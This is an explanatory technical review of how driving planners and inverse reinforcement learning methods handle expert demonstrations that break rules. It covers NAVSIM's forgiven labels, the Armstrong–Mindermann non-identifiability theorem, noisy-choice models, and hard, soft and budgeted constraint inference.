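If the labels hide lane-keeping failures in certain scenes, a planner trained on them should be worse at recognizing such failures in similar scenes. Guo and colleagues tested this with AUC, which here is the chance that the planner gives a randomly chosen passing path a better lane-keeping prediction than a randomly chosen failing one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

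On test scenes outside its training data, the planner's median AUC was 0.71 where the human driver had failed lane keeping, and 0.98 in other scenes matched for a similar number of failing candidates. Hydra-MDP, a second planner whose configuration uses the same label file, scored 0.66 and 0.98.

Scenes in which a human leaves the lane may be harder to judge. To correct for this, Guo and colleagues used the planner's drivable-area predictions, whose labels forgiveness hadn't changed. If the scenes were harder in general, those predictions should have been less accurate too. After this correction the gap was still 0.24, almost as large as before. In the forgiven training scenes, the drivable-area predictions picked out lane-keeping failures nearly as well (0.62) as the lane-keeping predictions did (0.65).

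### Forgiving, restoring or abstaining

A developer can handle a check that the human driver failed in at least three ways. The first, used in the published labels, is to forgive the violation and mark every candidate as passing. The second is to restore each candidate's original result. The third is to abstain, which leaves the check out of training for that scene on the assumption that the rule cannot be used to judge it. An inability to judge the candidates would not justify passing them all. Guo and colleagues note that software for generating training labels already lets a labeling rule abstain.

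They compared all three by training the released GTRS-Dense planner for another 300 steps, with three random seeds for each option. The table shows score differences relative to further training on the published labels, in points out of 100, scored without forgiveness. "Unclear" marks a difference that failed their test for a reliable effect. Forgiven scenes here are the 1,816 of 12,146 test scenes in which the human scored zero on at least one of the five checks.

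| Measure | Original results restored | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping, forgiven scenes | +2.5 to +3.5 | +0.6 to +0.8 (unclear) |
| Lane keeping, all scenes | +0.8 to +1.0 | +0.2 to +0.3 |
| Plan consistency, forgiven scenes | −7.6 to −6.3 | −1.8 to −0.1 (unclear) |
| Plan consistency, all scenes | −2.7 to −1.6 | −0.6 to 0.0 (unclear) |
| Overall score, all scenes | −0.2 to +0.1 (unclear) | 0.0 to +0.2 (unclear) |

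Restoring the labels had the expected effect on lane keeping, and the effect was largest where the published labels had been overwritten. The planner also detected lane-keeping failures better in unfamiliar forgiven scenes, with an AUC 0.11 to 0.13 higher than with the published labels. A gap between forgiven and matched scenes remained, perhaps because the planner started from weights trained with forgiveness.

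However, successive plans agreed less with each other, which can make a ride jerky. This happened even in scenes where the lane-keeping result didn't change, so it isn't only a side effect of returning to the lane. The experiment doesn't identify the cause.

The overall score shows no clear difference, partly because lane keeping and plan consistency each have a weight of only 2 out of 16. A one-point change in either moves the total by about an eighth of a point. The gain in lane keeping would add roughly 0.1 points and the loss of consistency would subtract 0.2 to 0.3, so the net effect is no larger than the uncertainty in each run. A developer who looked only at the overall score would see no reason to prefer either set of labels.

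The lane-keeping gain in forgiven scenes doesn't show that restoring the labels made the planner safer, because it is measured by the same check that the human failed. If the driver was avoiding a truck, a planner that scores better may simply stay behind it. The retrained planner's paths were only 5 to 8 centimeters farther from the human's on average, but a few could have changed much more. Restoring every label assumes that the check, rather than the human, was always right.

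Abstaining makes neither assumption, but the planner also learned little from it. The small gain in lane keeping across all scenes was no longer reliable after 530 steps. This result may understate what abstention can do, because the planner had already learned from the forgiving labels, and leaving a check out provides no signal to correct what it learned. Training from scratch would be a fairer test.

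A developer could also narrow the rule to forgive only candidates that stay close to the human's path. This would let a planner pass the truck as the driver did without approving paths that leave the road. By Guo and colleagues' figures, a half-meter limit would forgive about 9% of the lane-keeping failures that the current rule forgives in scenes with mixed results. It would still reward a planner for copying a distracted driver, so the developer would also need to find out why the driver crossed the line.

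### Letting written rules correct the driver

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, make the opposite choice from NAVSIM. When a demonstration conflicts with a written rule, their method favors the rule. They first trained a model to copy expert driving, using about 20,000 images from the CARLA driving simulator. They then refined it by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several actions and learns to prefer those that earn more reward. The reward for an action $a$ was

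$$R(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r}s_r(a)+0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{pass}}}{n}-\lVert a-a^{*}\rVert^{2}$$

where $n$ is the number of rules that apply in the scene, $s_r$ is +1 if the action satisfies rule $r$ and −1 if it breaks it, $n_{\text{pass}}$ is the number of rules satisfied, and $a^*$ is what the expert did. The last term keeps the model close to the expert, but the rules usually outweigh it. If one rule applies, obeying it instead of breaking it is worth 2.05 points, while the largest possible penalty for disagreeing with the expert's throttle is 1 point.

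The rules came from the UK Highway Code and covered safe speed for the conditions, following distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. On about 3,600 test images, the share of rule checks passed rose from 92.9% after copying alone to 97.6% with the best of three reinforcement-learning methods. The largest gains were on roads classified as icy, where driving at a safe speed rose from 43.6% of the time to 100%, and in scenes that required giving way to pedestrians, where compliance rose from 0% to 100%. Following distance improved by only a few percentage points.

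Dagda and colleagues take the icy-road result as evidence that the demonstrations broke the rules. But their demonstrations came from a simulation, in which an automated agent drove the cars, following a route and reacting to red lights and obstacles ahead. If it drove too fast on ice, that was probably because nobody had programmed it to slow down, which is closer to a mistake than to a risk a driver had weighed. Overriding such an expert loses little, because its violations reflect no judgment worth keeping.

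Some of the roads counted as "icy" may also have been only wet. Dagda and colleagues describe collecting data in clear and rainy weather and do not mention ice. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, classified the road surface from camera images. The same checks supplied the training reward and the final grades, so a misclassified road would count as icy in both. During the test, the refined model predicted actions for recorded images and did not control a car.

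Some of the improvement may also have come from extra training. The refined model matched the expert's steering and throttle better than the copying model did, which suggests that the copying model was undertrained. The experiments drop one rule at a time from the reward but never all three, so they can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of more training.

In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) corrected the demonstrations instead of the reward. They added explicit traffic-sign rules to eight existing planners, ran them in simulation, and kept only the drives that obeyed the relevant sign and reached the destination. They then trained a planner called PlanT-2 on the best of these. The share of test drives that obeyed the sign and arrived rose from 5.9% to 72.3%, while the standard planners they tested scored between 2.9% and 9.0%. The retrained planner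 also received the signs as an input, which the original lacked, so better demonstrations account for only part of the gain.

Both projects show that a written rule can produce behavior that the original training did not. Neither gives a planner credit for breaking a rule when it should, such as when a truck blocks the lane, so neither shows how often overriding a human driver would make the driving worse.

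## A proof that behavior alone cannot separate preference from error

NAVSIM's filter assumes that a human driver who fails a check had a good reason, while rewards built from the Highway Code assume that the rule was right. Without some such assumption, a learner cannot work out which violations the driver intended, however many recordings it has. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even complete knowledge of what a person does in every possible situation could not rule out any goal.

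### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in two parts. The reward $R$ gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1, and represents what the person wants. The planner $p$ turns a reward into a policy $\pi$, a complete account of what the person does in each situation. All of the person's skill, biases, false beliefs and lapses belong to the planner. A planner and a reward are compatible with the observed behavior if

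$$p(R)=\pi$$

The learner knows the policy $\pi$ and has to find both the planner $p$ and the reward $R$, which is like knowing that two numbers add up to ten and having to name them. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$.

Suppose a driver stops when a car is coming and rolls through when the road is clear. Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three rows below degenerate pairs. All five rows fit the driver's behavior perfectly.

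| What the driver wants | How the driver acts on it | What a system pursuing that goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (every action scores 0) | Follows a fixed routine | Anything at all |
| To do exactly what the recordings show (those actions score 1, others 0) | Picks the highest immediate score | Copy the driver, mistakes included |
| To avoid what the recordings show (those actions score −1, others 0) | Picks the lowest immediate score | Roll in front of traffic and stop on clear roads |
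| To save time without crashing | Weighs the two, with some lapses | Save time safely, without the lapses |
| To waste time and crash | Weighs the two and picks the worst option, with the same lapses | Seek delays and crashes |

The degenerate pairs resemble extreme versions of familiar explanations. In the first, every rolled stop is a purposeless habit. In the second, the driver wants to roll every stop, and in the third, every rolled stop is an error.

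Choosing the wrong row can lead to high regret, which is the difference between the best result a system could have achieved and the result it got. Whatever policy the system follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show how large the regret would usually be.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

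The hypothesis that a driver wants to crash and always fails is absurd, and scientists usually dismiss such hypotheses by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

Take the shortest program for any compatible pair. Running its planner on its reward gives the policy, so the program already contains everything needed to generate the behavior. A few more lines turn that policy into a degenerate pair, for example by adding a reward of zero and a planner that ignores it. If those lines have length $c$, then

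$$K(\text{degenerate pair})\le \min_{p(R)=\pi}K(p,R)+c$$

In a reasonable programming language, $c$ is small no matter how complicated the person is. Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward also adds little complexity, so a description of the driver as wanting to crash is about as simple as one of the driver as wanting to arrive. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

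This part of the argument shows only that degenerate pairs are *nearly* the simplest. Under a standard simplicity rule, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's probability. If the sensible pair were the simplest and a degenerate one took 20 more bits, the degenerate one would be about a million times less likely. The argument therefore also depends on the sensible pair being clearly more complicated than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture.

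They support it by pointing out how much a sensible pair has to specify. It must give the size of every bias and account for why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments about what is rational also differ between cultures, and one person's judgment can change with the order of the questions. But the brain that produces the behavior is complicated too, so a complicated sensible pair might still be the shortest way to generate that behavior. The shortest program for a driver, though, may not divide into goals and planning at all, in which case it would predict every stop without identifying what the driver wants.

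The problem of reversed signs remains even if the conjecture is false. To rule out the driver who wants to crash, we have to assume that people's actions usually serve their goals. This assumption is short, but no recording can establish it. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind "normative", and infer that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what others want.

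### Three drivers who roll through 30 of 100 signs

The same difficulty arises with explanations that nobody would call absurd. Suppose a driver comes to 100 stop signs and rolls through 30.

The driver may prefer stopping, but not strongly. In a noisy-choice model, which economists call a logit model and machine-learning researchers call Boltzmann rationality, people choose better options more often but not always. If stopping is worth $u$ more than rolling, then

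$$P(\text{stop})=\frac{e^{u}}{1+e^{u}}=0.7,\qquad u=\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx 0.85$$

The driver may instead intend to stop every time but roll through by mistake on 30% of approaches. Or the driver may have formed a habit, with the chance of rolling rising steadily from 0% at the first sign to 60% at the last, averaging 30%. All three models predict 30 rolled stops.

The preference of 0.85 is measured in units that have no fixed size. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that rescaling the rewards does not change the choices if the noise is rescaled to match. A driver with a preference of 8.5 and ten times the noise would behave identically. To learn how many seconds a full stop is worth to the driver, a researcher would need choices in which the driver trades stopping against time.

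The noise is also ambiguous. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists attribute it to factors that the driver knows and the observer doesn't, which would make each roll the best choice at the time. An early machine learning method used the same formula but treated the randomness as error. A system that maximized the inferred reward would stop at all 100 signs. That would be right if the rolls were errors, but it would discard the driver's judgment if the driver had good reasons for them.

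The total can't separate the three models, but more detailed data can. The table takes each model in its simplest form.

| Evidence | Weak preference | Slips | Growing habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls in the first and last 50 signs | 15 and 15 | 15 and 15 | About 7 and 23 |
| Rolls at the next 100 signs | 30 | 30 | 60, if the habit stops growing |
| Share rolled when traffic doubles the value of stopping | 16% | 30% | Unchanged |
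| After crossing the line | Drives on | Brakes late, if the driver notices | Drives on |

The order of the rolls can reveal the habit. If the rolls were spread at random, only about one record in 2,300 would have seven or fewer of the 30 in its first half. The trend test on the Bedford flight recorder used the same reasoning. But a driver whose mornings became steadily busier could produce the same trend by choice.

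Context, such as whether there is traffic, separates a weak preference from slips, unless traffic also makes the driver more alert to signs. But the recordings must include quiet intersections, because a driver who always stops and one who stops only for traffic behave identically at busy ones, however many of them are recorded. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that when two goals make an action equally likely, observing it gives a learner no information about which goal is right.

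These tests work because each model specifies in advance how the driver turns goals into actions. They don't contradict the theorem, because its complete policy includes the order of the stops, the traffic and any late braking, and a degenerate pair would fit all of that too.

### Assuming a known kind of error

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods handle this ambiguity by assuming a planner, usually one that chooses noisily. Developers of language models make the same assumption when they learn from people's choices between two answers. They usually assume a constant noise level, but *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying it so that choices likely to reflect a bias count for less.

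Even a correct planner leaves some ambiguity. Rawat and Rust note that a reward equal to the logarithm of how often a person takes each action always fits the behavior perfectly. For the driver, this gives −0.36 for stopping and −1.20 for rolling, which differ by the same 0.85. But this reward can predict the wrong behavior on a road where rolling has different consequences. Researchers can remove most of the ambiguity if they know the true reward of one action in every situation, or if they observe the person in two environments where actions have different enough effects. Both remedies still rely on the assumed planner.

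Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, replaced some of the noise with specific errors. Their simulated people could hold false beliefs or give in to temptations they would have rejected from a distance. In one example, a person eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, reaching the café by a longer route that doesn't pass a donut shop. A model without temptation infers a preference for donuts. Their model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, because the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation.

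A driver could fit this pattern by planning to stop at every sign and then giving in when the road ahead looks clear. The model could infer that the driver prefers stopping even if most of the recordings show rolling, but that inference holds only if temptation is the cause. To check their results, Evans and colleagues asked 50 people about the restaurant example, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. That is barely a majority, and it measures agreement with human judgment rather than with anyone's actual preferences.

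A known error can even make preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever reward they prefer, whereas an overoptimistic person risks falling in to reach the larger reward, and so reveals which reward they value more.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that models assuming perfect choices tolerate no error in the assumed planner, while noisy-choice models tolerate some. Both can fail badly if the learner is even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future or what their actions lead to. There is then no guarantee that the error in the inferred reward stays below half of its maximum. For a stop sign, a small error about the chance that rolling through causes a crash could be enough to cause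 such a failure. This is another worst case, and Chan and colleagues found that more accurate models of behavior did reduce the error.

Recent work in economics is more encouraging, if the structure it assumes is right. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who limit their attention because attending takes effort, which plausibly explains some missed signs. In a benchmark case without hidden differences between people, a researcher can in principle infer preferences from choices, and then beliefs, including false ones. But if the researcher doesn't know people's initial beliefs, the method recovers only some features of what one of the options is worth to them.

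Noise can also help. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) analyzes experiments in which people judged which of two cages a sample came from. Without noise, a range of beliefs would fit their choices equally well. Similarly, a driver who stops at every sign shows that stopping is worth more to them than rolling, but not how much more. Assuming a particular form for the noise in the experiments lets researchers infer people's beliefs from how often they make each choice, although different beliefs can be hard to tell apart in practice.

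A changing habit is harder to model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives guarantees for inferring a person's goals while their behavior is still changing, again under assumptions such as noisy choice. But it studies people who are learning to act optimally, and a driver whose rolling habit is growing may be getting worse.

### Learning the errors from tasks with known goals

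A researcher could measure a person's errors where the goal is known, instead of assuming what kind of errors they make. On a driving test, for example, the goal is to stop at every sign, so a missed stop is probably a slip. The slip rate from the test could then help explain the same driver's behavior elsewhere.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated agents moving around small grids. One method trained a neural network to imitate the agent's planner on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used the network to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. A second method had no known rewards and learned the planner and the rewards together, starting from a planner trained to be optimal. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a system earned by pursuing the inferred rewards, averaged over 12 kinds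 of simulated agent, most of them biased.

| Planner used to infer the rewards | Average | Optimal agent | Noisy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner that assumes optimal choices | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |
| Network trained to assume optimal choices | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network trained to assume noisy choices | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
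| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| The same, without the near-optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The bottom row shows the theorem's effect in practice. When nothing indicated that the agents were trying to succeed, the method recovered almost nothing useful. Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. But the exact planner beat the network trained on known rewards for all six agents without noise, even those with biases, because the network only approximates planning. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximation outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. For most of the noisy agents, though, the exact planner did much worse.

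Both methods assume that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. The Bedford pilots would have violated that assumption because they behaved differently in training and on real flights. Under a planner learned from their training sessions, the skipped control checks might have looked like a series of slips or a change of goals.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model to predict rewards directly from behavior, without a planner, again using tasks with known rewards. This avoids having to describe people's errors, but it still works only if the relationship between behavior and goals holds on new tasks.

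### Adding evidence beyond the recording

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet instead of folding. She may want to win the money and think her cards are probably better than Bob's. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, her code would be another kind of evidence, because anyone could read it to see whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

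Nobody can directly inspect how a driver makes decisions, but a camera might show whether the driver looked at the sign, and an investigator could ask whether the driver saw it. Answers are behavior too, so a complete policy would include them and the theorem would still apply. They help because people are willing to assume that "I didn't see it" is usually true. Once a learner may use such assumptions, the theorem no longer shows that the driver's goals cannot be inferred.

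*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of feedback as choices people make to serve their goals. A robot can interpret being pushed aside or switched off in this way. This assumes that people correct what they dislike. The assumption fails in a town where everyone rolls through stop signs, because nobody objects.

Drivers' responses to sanctions are ambiguous too. If a driver stops at every sign for a month after getting a ticket, the earlier rolling stops were probably within their control. But the ticket may also have made the driver look harder for signs, which would reduce slips as well.

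Informative language can help a great deal. In *QuickLAP* (2025), a robot arm learned from people's physical corrections, and adding language cut the error in the inferred reward from 0.102 to 0.044. Language without the corrections did about as well (0.043), although the language model interpreting the words was also given a description of each correction. *Masked IRL* (2025) combined demonstrations with instructions and needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier methods that used language.

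A learner could also ask only where it is uncertain. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that looks for aspects of a task that vary widely between demonstrations, explains what it is unsure about and requests new demonstrations. This should work for a driver who rolls through 30 stop signs in 100. It would work poorly for normalized deviance, because if everyone rolls through every stop sign, the demonstrations agree and the robot would not ask.

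Surveys could fill that gap even if the answers are biased. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) shows that what people say they would do can help identify the causes of what they actually do, even when the two differ. The answers must reflect the same hidden traits that drive the behavior, and the researcher needs both kinds of data for the same people. With separate datasets, the method gives only a range of possible values. To study stop signs, researchers would therefore have to survey the drivers in the recordings, using questions that can detect a habit those drivers may no longer notice.

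## Learning constraints from experts who sometimes break them

Constraint inference assumes that the learner already knows the goal, which removes some of the ambiguity between preference and error. If experts want to arrive quickly but keep taking a longer route, something about the shorter route is probably off limits. The original method works when experts always obey the limit, but it can't learn the limit if they sometimes break it. Later methods can learn the limit and how often experts broke it, but determining why they broke it requires other information.

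### How one violation rules out a constraint

In their survey, Liu and colleagues count maximum-entropy inference among the most studied approaches. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to constraints. They apply the noisy-choice model to whole paths, so that paths with higher rewards are more likely, and add that a path breaking a constraint is impossible. If $R(\xi)$ is the total reward of path $\xi$ and $C$ is a set of forbidden cells or actions, then

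$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\xi)}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\xi'}e^{R(\xi')}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\xi')$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}_C$ is 1 if the path obeys every constraint and 0 if it breaks any. $Z(C)$ adds up the allowed paths so that the probabilities sum to one. For $N$ independent demonstrations, the learner multiplies the probabilities:

$$P(\mathcal{D}\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N}e^{R(\xi_i)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\xi_i)$$

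The learner then picks the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely. It can't change the rewards or the recorded paths, so it can only shrink $Z(C)$, by forbidding high-reward paths that no expert took.

A grid with three rows and three columns shows how this works. An expert starts in the middle of the left column and finishes in the middle of the right column. Each move goes one column to the right, either straight or diagonally, so there are three routes. A straight move costs 1 and a diagonal move costs 1.5.

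| Route | Reward | Probability if every cell is open | Probability if the center is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the center | −2 | 58% | 0 |
| Above the center | −3 | 21% | 50% |
| Below the center | −3 | 21% | 50% |

Suppose the center really is forbidden, and 20 experts all go around it, some above and some below. Their routes are about 29 million times as likely if the center is forbidden as if it is open $\left((0.5/0.212)^{20}\right)$, so the learner correctly forbids it.

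If one of the 20 experts goes through the center, the product for a forbidden center contains a zero, so the true constraint has a likelihood of exactly zero, no matter how many other experts avoid the center. The learner concludes that the center is open, even though the chance of at least 19 of 20 experts avoiding an open center is only about one in a million.

The zero comes from assuming that experts never break a constraint. If the learner instead assumed that experts ignore the constraint on 5% of their trips, the same 20 routes would be about 350,000 times as likely with a forbidden center as with an open one.

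Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and they suggest relaxing this requirement in future work. One of their examples is a speed limit of 100 km/h. On real recordings, the inferred limit could never be lower than the fastest speed in the data, so one faster driver could raise it and adding slower drivers would not lower it again. NASA's accepted limit for O-ring erosion changed in much the same way.

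### Places that nobody visited

The method can instead forbid too much where experts never go. If the learner may forbid anything, the best fit always forbids every cell and action missing from the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time, choosing whichever best explains the missing behavior, and stopping when another constraint would barely improve the fit.

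In one test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. The method found the obstacle but also marked three squares that were not part of it. If one volunteer had stepped over the obstacle, the method could not have marked the squares on that person's path.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOCI, a method that keeps this veto. MOCI is designed to separate limits that everyone shares from preferences that differ between people. For example, some drivers want the shortest route and others want scenery, but the same speed limit applies to all of them. MOCI first estimates which type of expert produced each path and what each type prefers. It then adds constraints that improve the overall fit across all types, and repeats both steps.

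In the main test, ten paths came from a simulated expert that preferred grass and ten from one that preferred rocks, with water off limits to both. MOCI recovered the water constraint and both preferences, but it also put constraints on dry tiles that neither expert had visited. On a small grid, its mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods.

Separating the two preferences seems to explain little of that gain. Over 50 runs, the average error was 0.027 for a version that assumed a single type of expert and 0.023 for the version with two types, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Most of the larger gain over the earlier methods may come from estimating the rewards instead of taking them as given.

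MOCI treats a cell as a possible constraint only if no expert of any type ever entered it, so one expert wading through the water once would open that cell to everyone. It therefore can't recognize that impatient drivers accept a risk that cautious ones refuse, which would make it useful for rule-breaking. Shah and colleagues state that it can't handle a speed limit that experts usually respect but occasionally break. It would also miss normalized deviance, because all types of driver in a town may habitually break the same rule.

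### Constraints that can bend

Other methods let a constraint be partly broken. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the indicator with a neural network that gives each action in each situation a feasibility between 0 and 1. The feasibility of a path is the product of the feasibilities of its steps. Training raises the feasibility of what the experts do and lowers the feasibility of what the learner's policy does. A small extra term pushes the values toward 1, so that the network forbids no more than necessary.

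Anwar and colleagues were still looking for hard constraints. They made the indicator continuous so that a network could learn it in environments too large to check cell by cell, but the change also removes the veto. In the grid example, let $\varphi$ be the feasibility of the center. The best fit to one trip in 20 through the center satisfies

$$\frac{\varphi e^{-2}}{\varphi e^{-2}+2e^{-3}}=0.05,\qquad \varphi\approx 0.039$$

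Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, instead subtract a penalty $k$ from the reward for breaking a constraint. Their motivating example is a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency, which is a tolerated risk. Since $e^{R-k}=e^{R}e^{-k}$, a penalty of $k$ has the same effect on this grid as a feasibility of $e^{-k}$. The penalty that fits the 20 trips is about 3.25, equivalent to a little over three straight moves.

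Glazier and colleagues also convert each penalty into a probability that a constraint exists, by comparing the penalty with how much the rewards vary. If experts often break a rule, its penalty and its probability of counting as a constraint are both lower, whether they broke it on purpose or by accident.

*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) uses a cost budget, which limits only the average amount of violation. The method fixes the budget in advance and learns the cost of each action. It alternates between finding the best policy within the budget and raising the cost of that policy's actions, as long as the experts' average cost stays within the budget. If the budget is 1 and experts go through the center on 5% of trips, the cost of the center can rise to 20, because $0.05\times20=1$. A budget of 0.05 and a cost of 1 would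 describe the same constraint, which lets a system optimizing for the shortest route go through the center on 5% of trips.

These forms give the same results on the original grid but different results on a new one, such as a grid where going above or below the center costs 6 instead of 3. For the table, we assume that the system chooses with the same noise as the experts, except that it uses its whole budget where it has one.

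| Form of constraint | What the learner infers | Trips through the center, original grid | Trips through the center, longer detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | The center is open | 58% | 96% |
| Feasibility or penalty | Feasibility 0.039, or penalty 3.25 | 5% | 51% |
| Average budget | 5 passes per 100 trips | 5% | 5% |

With a penalty, the system breaks the rule more often when it has more to gain. This is a sensible prediction for an expert who was weighing the risk, but not for one who went through the center by mistake, because a longer detour doesn't make mistakes more likely. A fixed budget keeps the rate of violations constant, which may fit mistakes, but it would hold back an expert who had good reason to cross more often. So when engineers choose the form of the constraint, they also assume a reason for the violations, even if they never discuss it.

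In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that this difference holds more generally. Corrections added to the reward can fail to keep a policy safe in a new environment, because different rewards or dynamics can cancel them out. Costs learned separately from the reward preserve safety better where the two environments overlap, but the guarantees for learning them require more data.

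### One budget for three explanations

Tolerated risk, mistakes and normalized deviance need different budgets, but the learned budget depends only on how often the experts broke the rule. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recorded trips go through the forbidden center, a violation rate of 5%.

| Explanation | How the 50 violations came about | Learned budget | Appropriate budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerated risk | The expert was in a hurry and saw that the center was clear | 0.05 | Up to 0.05, in similar conditions |
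| Mistake | The expert forgot, at random times | 0.05 | 0, or as close as possible |
| Normalized deviance | The rate rose steadily from 0% to 10% | 0.05 | 0, as before the drift |

If the record contained only the last 200 trips, the learned budget for the drifting group would be 0.09, and nothing in the calculation would show that the group had once kept to zero.

Gaurav and colleagues note that soft constraints can account for violations in the demonstrations. This is true in that a violation no longer makes the method fail. But an idealized version of their procedure provably ends with a policy that produces the same paths as the expert, if only one policy earns the expert's reward. So if the expert breaks the rule on 5% of trips, a learner that succeeds completely will too.

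They conjecture that if the experts are not performing optimally, their method will learn different constraints, under which the demonstrations would be optimal. Those constraints would then allow a driver's lapses.

The same assumption can also lead the learner to infer constraints that don't exist. Yue and colleagues show that this kind of learner has to treat an action as forbidden if it would earn more than what the expert does, since otherwise the expert could have done better. For example, if a driver doesn't take a faster road because they don't know about it, the learner would infer that the road is closed.

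As with the stop signs, an average budget doesn't control where the violations happen, and a system that maximizes reward will commit them where they gain the most reward. Suppose that on 900 of the 1,000 trips the center is quiet and crossing it saves one minute. On the other 100 it is crowded, but crossing saves five minutes because the detour is congested too. The experts crossed 50 times, always when it was quiet, and saved 50 minutes. A reward-maximizing system with the same budget would make all 50 crossings through the crowd and save 250 minutes.

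The learned costs can prevent this if the recordings show when the center was crowded. Because the experts never crossed then, the learner can raise the cost of a crowded crossing as far as it likes without pushing the experts over the budget. If crowding is missing from the data, a crowded crossing costs the same as a quiet one. (Limits on the worst outcomes, instead of the average, are another possible remedy.)

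### A benchmark with violating experts

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when demonstrations break the constraint. They chose the constraints themselves and trained simulated experts to follow them. They could not use human drivers as the experts because nobody knows exactly which constraints real drivers obey, so there would be no correct answer to score against.

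Five of their environments simulate robots. The Half-Cheetah, for example, earns reward for distance and can run backward more easily than forward, but must not go back past a set line. Two highway environments place a simulated car in recorded traffic. The car must stay below 40 meters per second in one and at least 20 meters from other vehicles in the other.

They compared four methods:

- GACL trains a network to tell expert behavior from the learner's, and subtracts heavily from the reward for behavior that looks unlike the expert's.
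- BC2L trains a similar classifier, but uses it as a constraint instead of changing the reward.
- MECL is the maximum-entropy method with a learned feasibility.
- VICRL learns a range of plausible feasibilities for each action instead of a single value.

The next table shows how often the resulting policies broke the true constraint when the demonstrations contained no violations.

| Method | Half-Cheetah | Ant | Pendulum | Walker | Swimmer |
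|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 42% |
| BC2L | 47% | 0% | 58% | 0% | 84% |
| MECL | 40% | 0% | 73% | 19% | 88% |
| VICRL | 0% | 2% | 39% | 7% | 59% |

Even when the experts obeyed the constraint, every method either broke it in more than a third of runs in at least two environments or came close to total failure in one. On the highway tasks, the methods broke it in 14% to 41% of runs.

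Liu and colleagues then made the simulated experts take random actions, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the recorded paths contained a violation. In the Half-Cheetah environment, as this share rose, the learned policies broke the constraint more often and earned less reward while obeying it. GACL and BC2L declined most. MECL declined least, although its performance also dropped significantly at 80%. MECL may seem robust partly because it started out worse. With clean data, it already broke the constraint in 40% of runs, while GACL broke it in none.

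Random actions imitate slips reasonably well, but not tolerated risks or normalized deviance, because they don't depend on the gain, the danger or the date. The scoring also treats the violations as mistakes, because it always counts the original constraint as the right answer. If the experts had been taking justified risks, a method that allowed some violations might deserve a better score.

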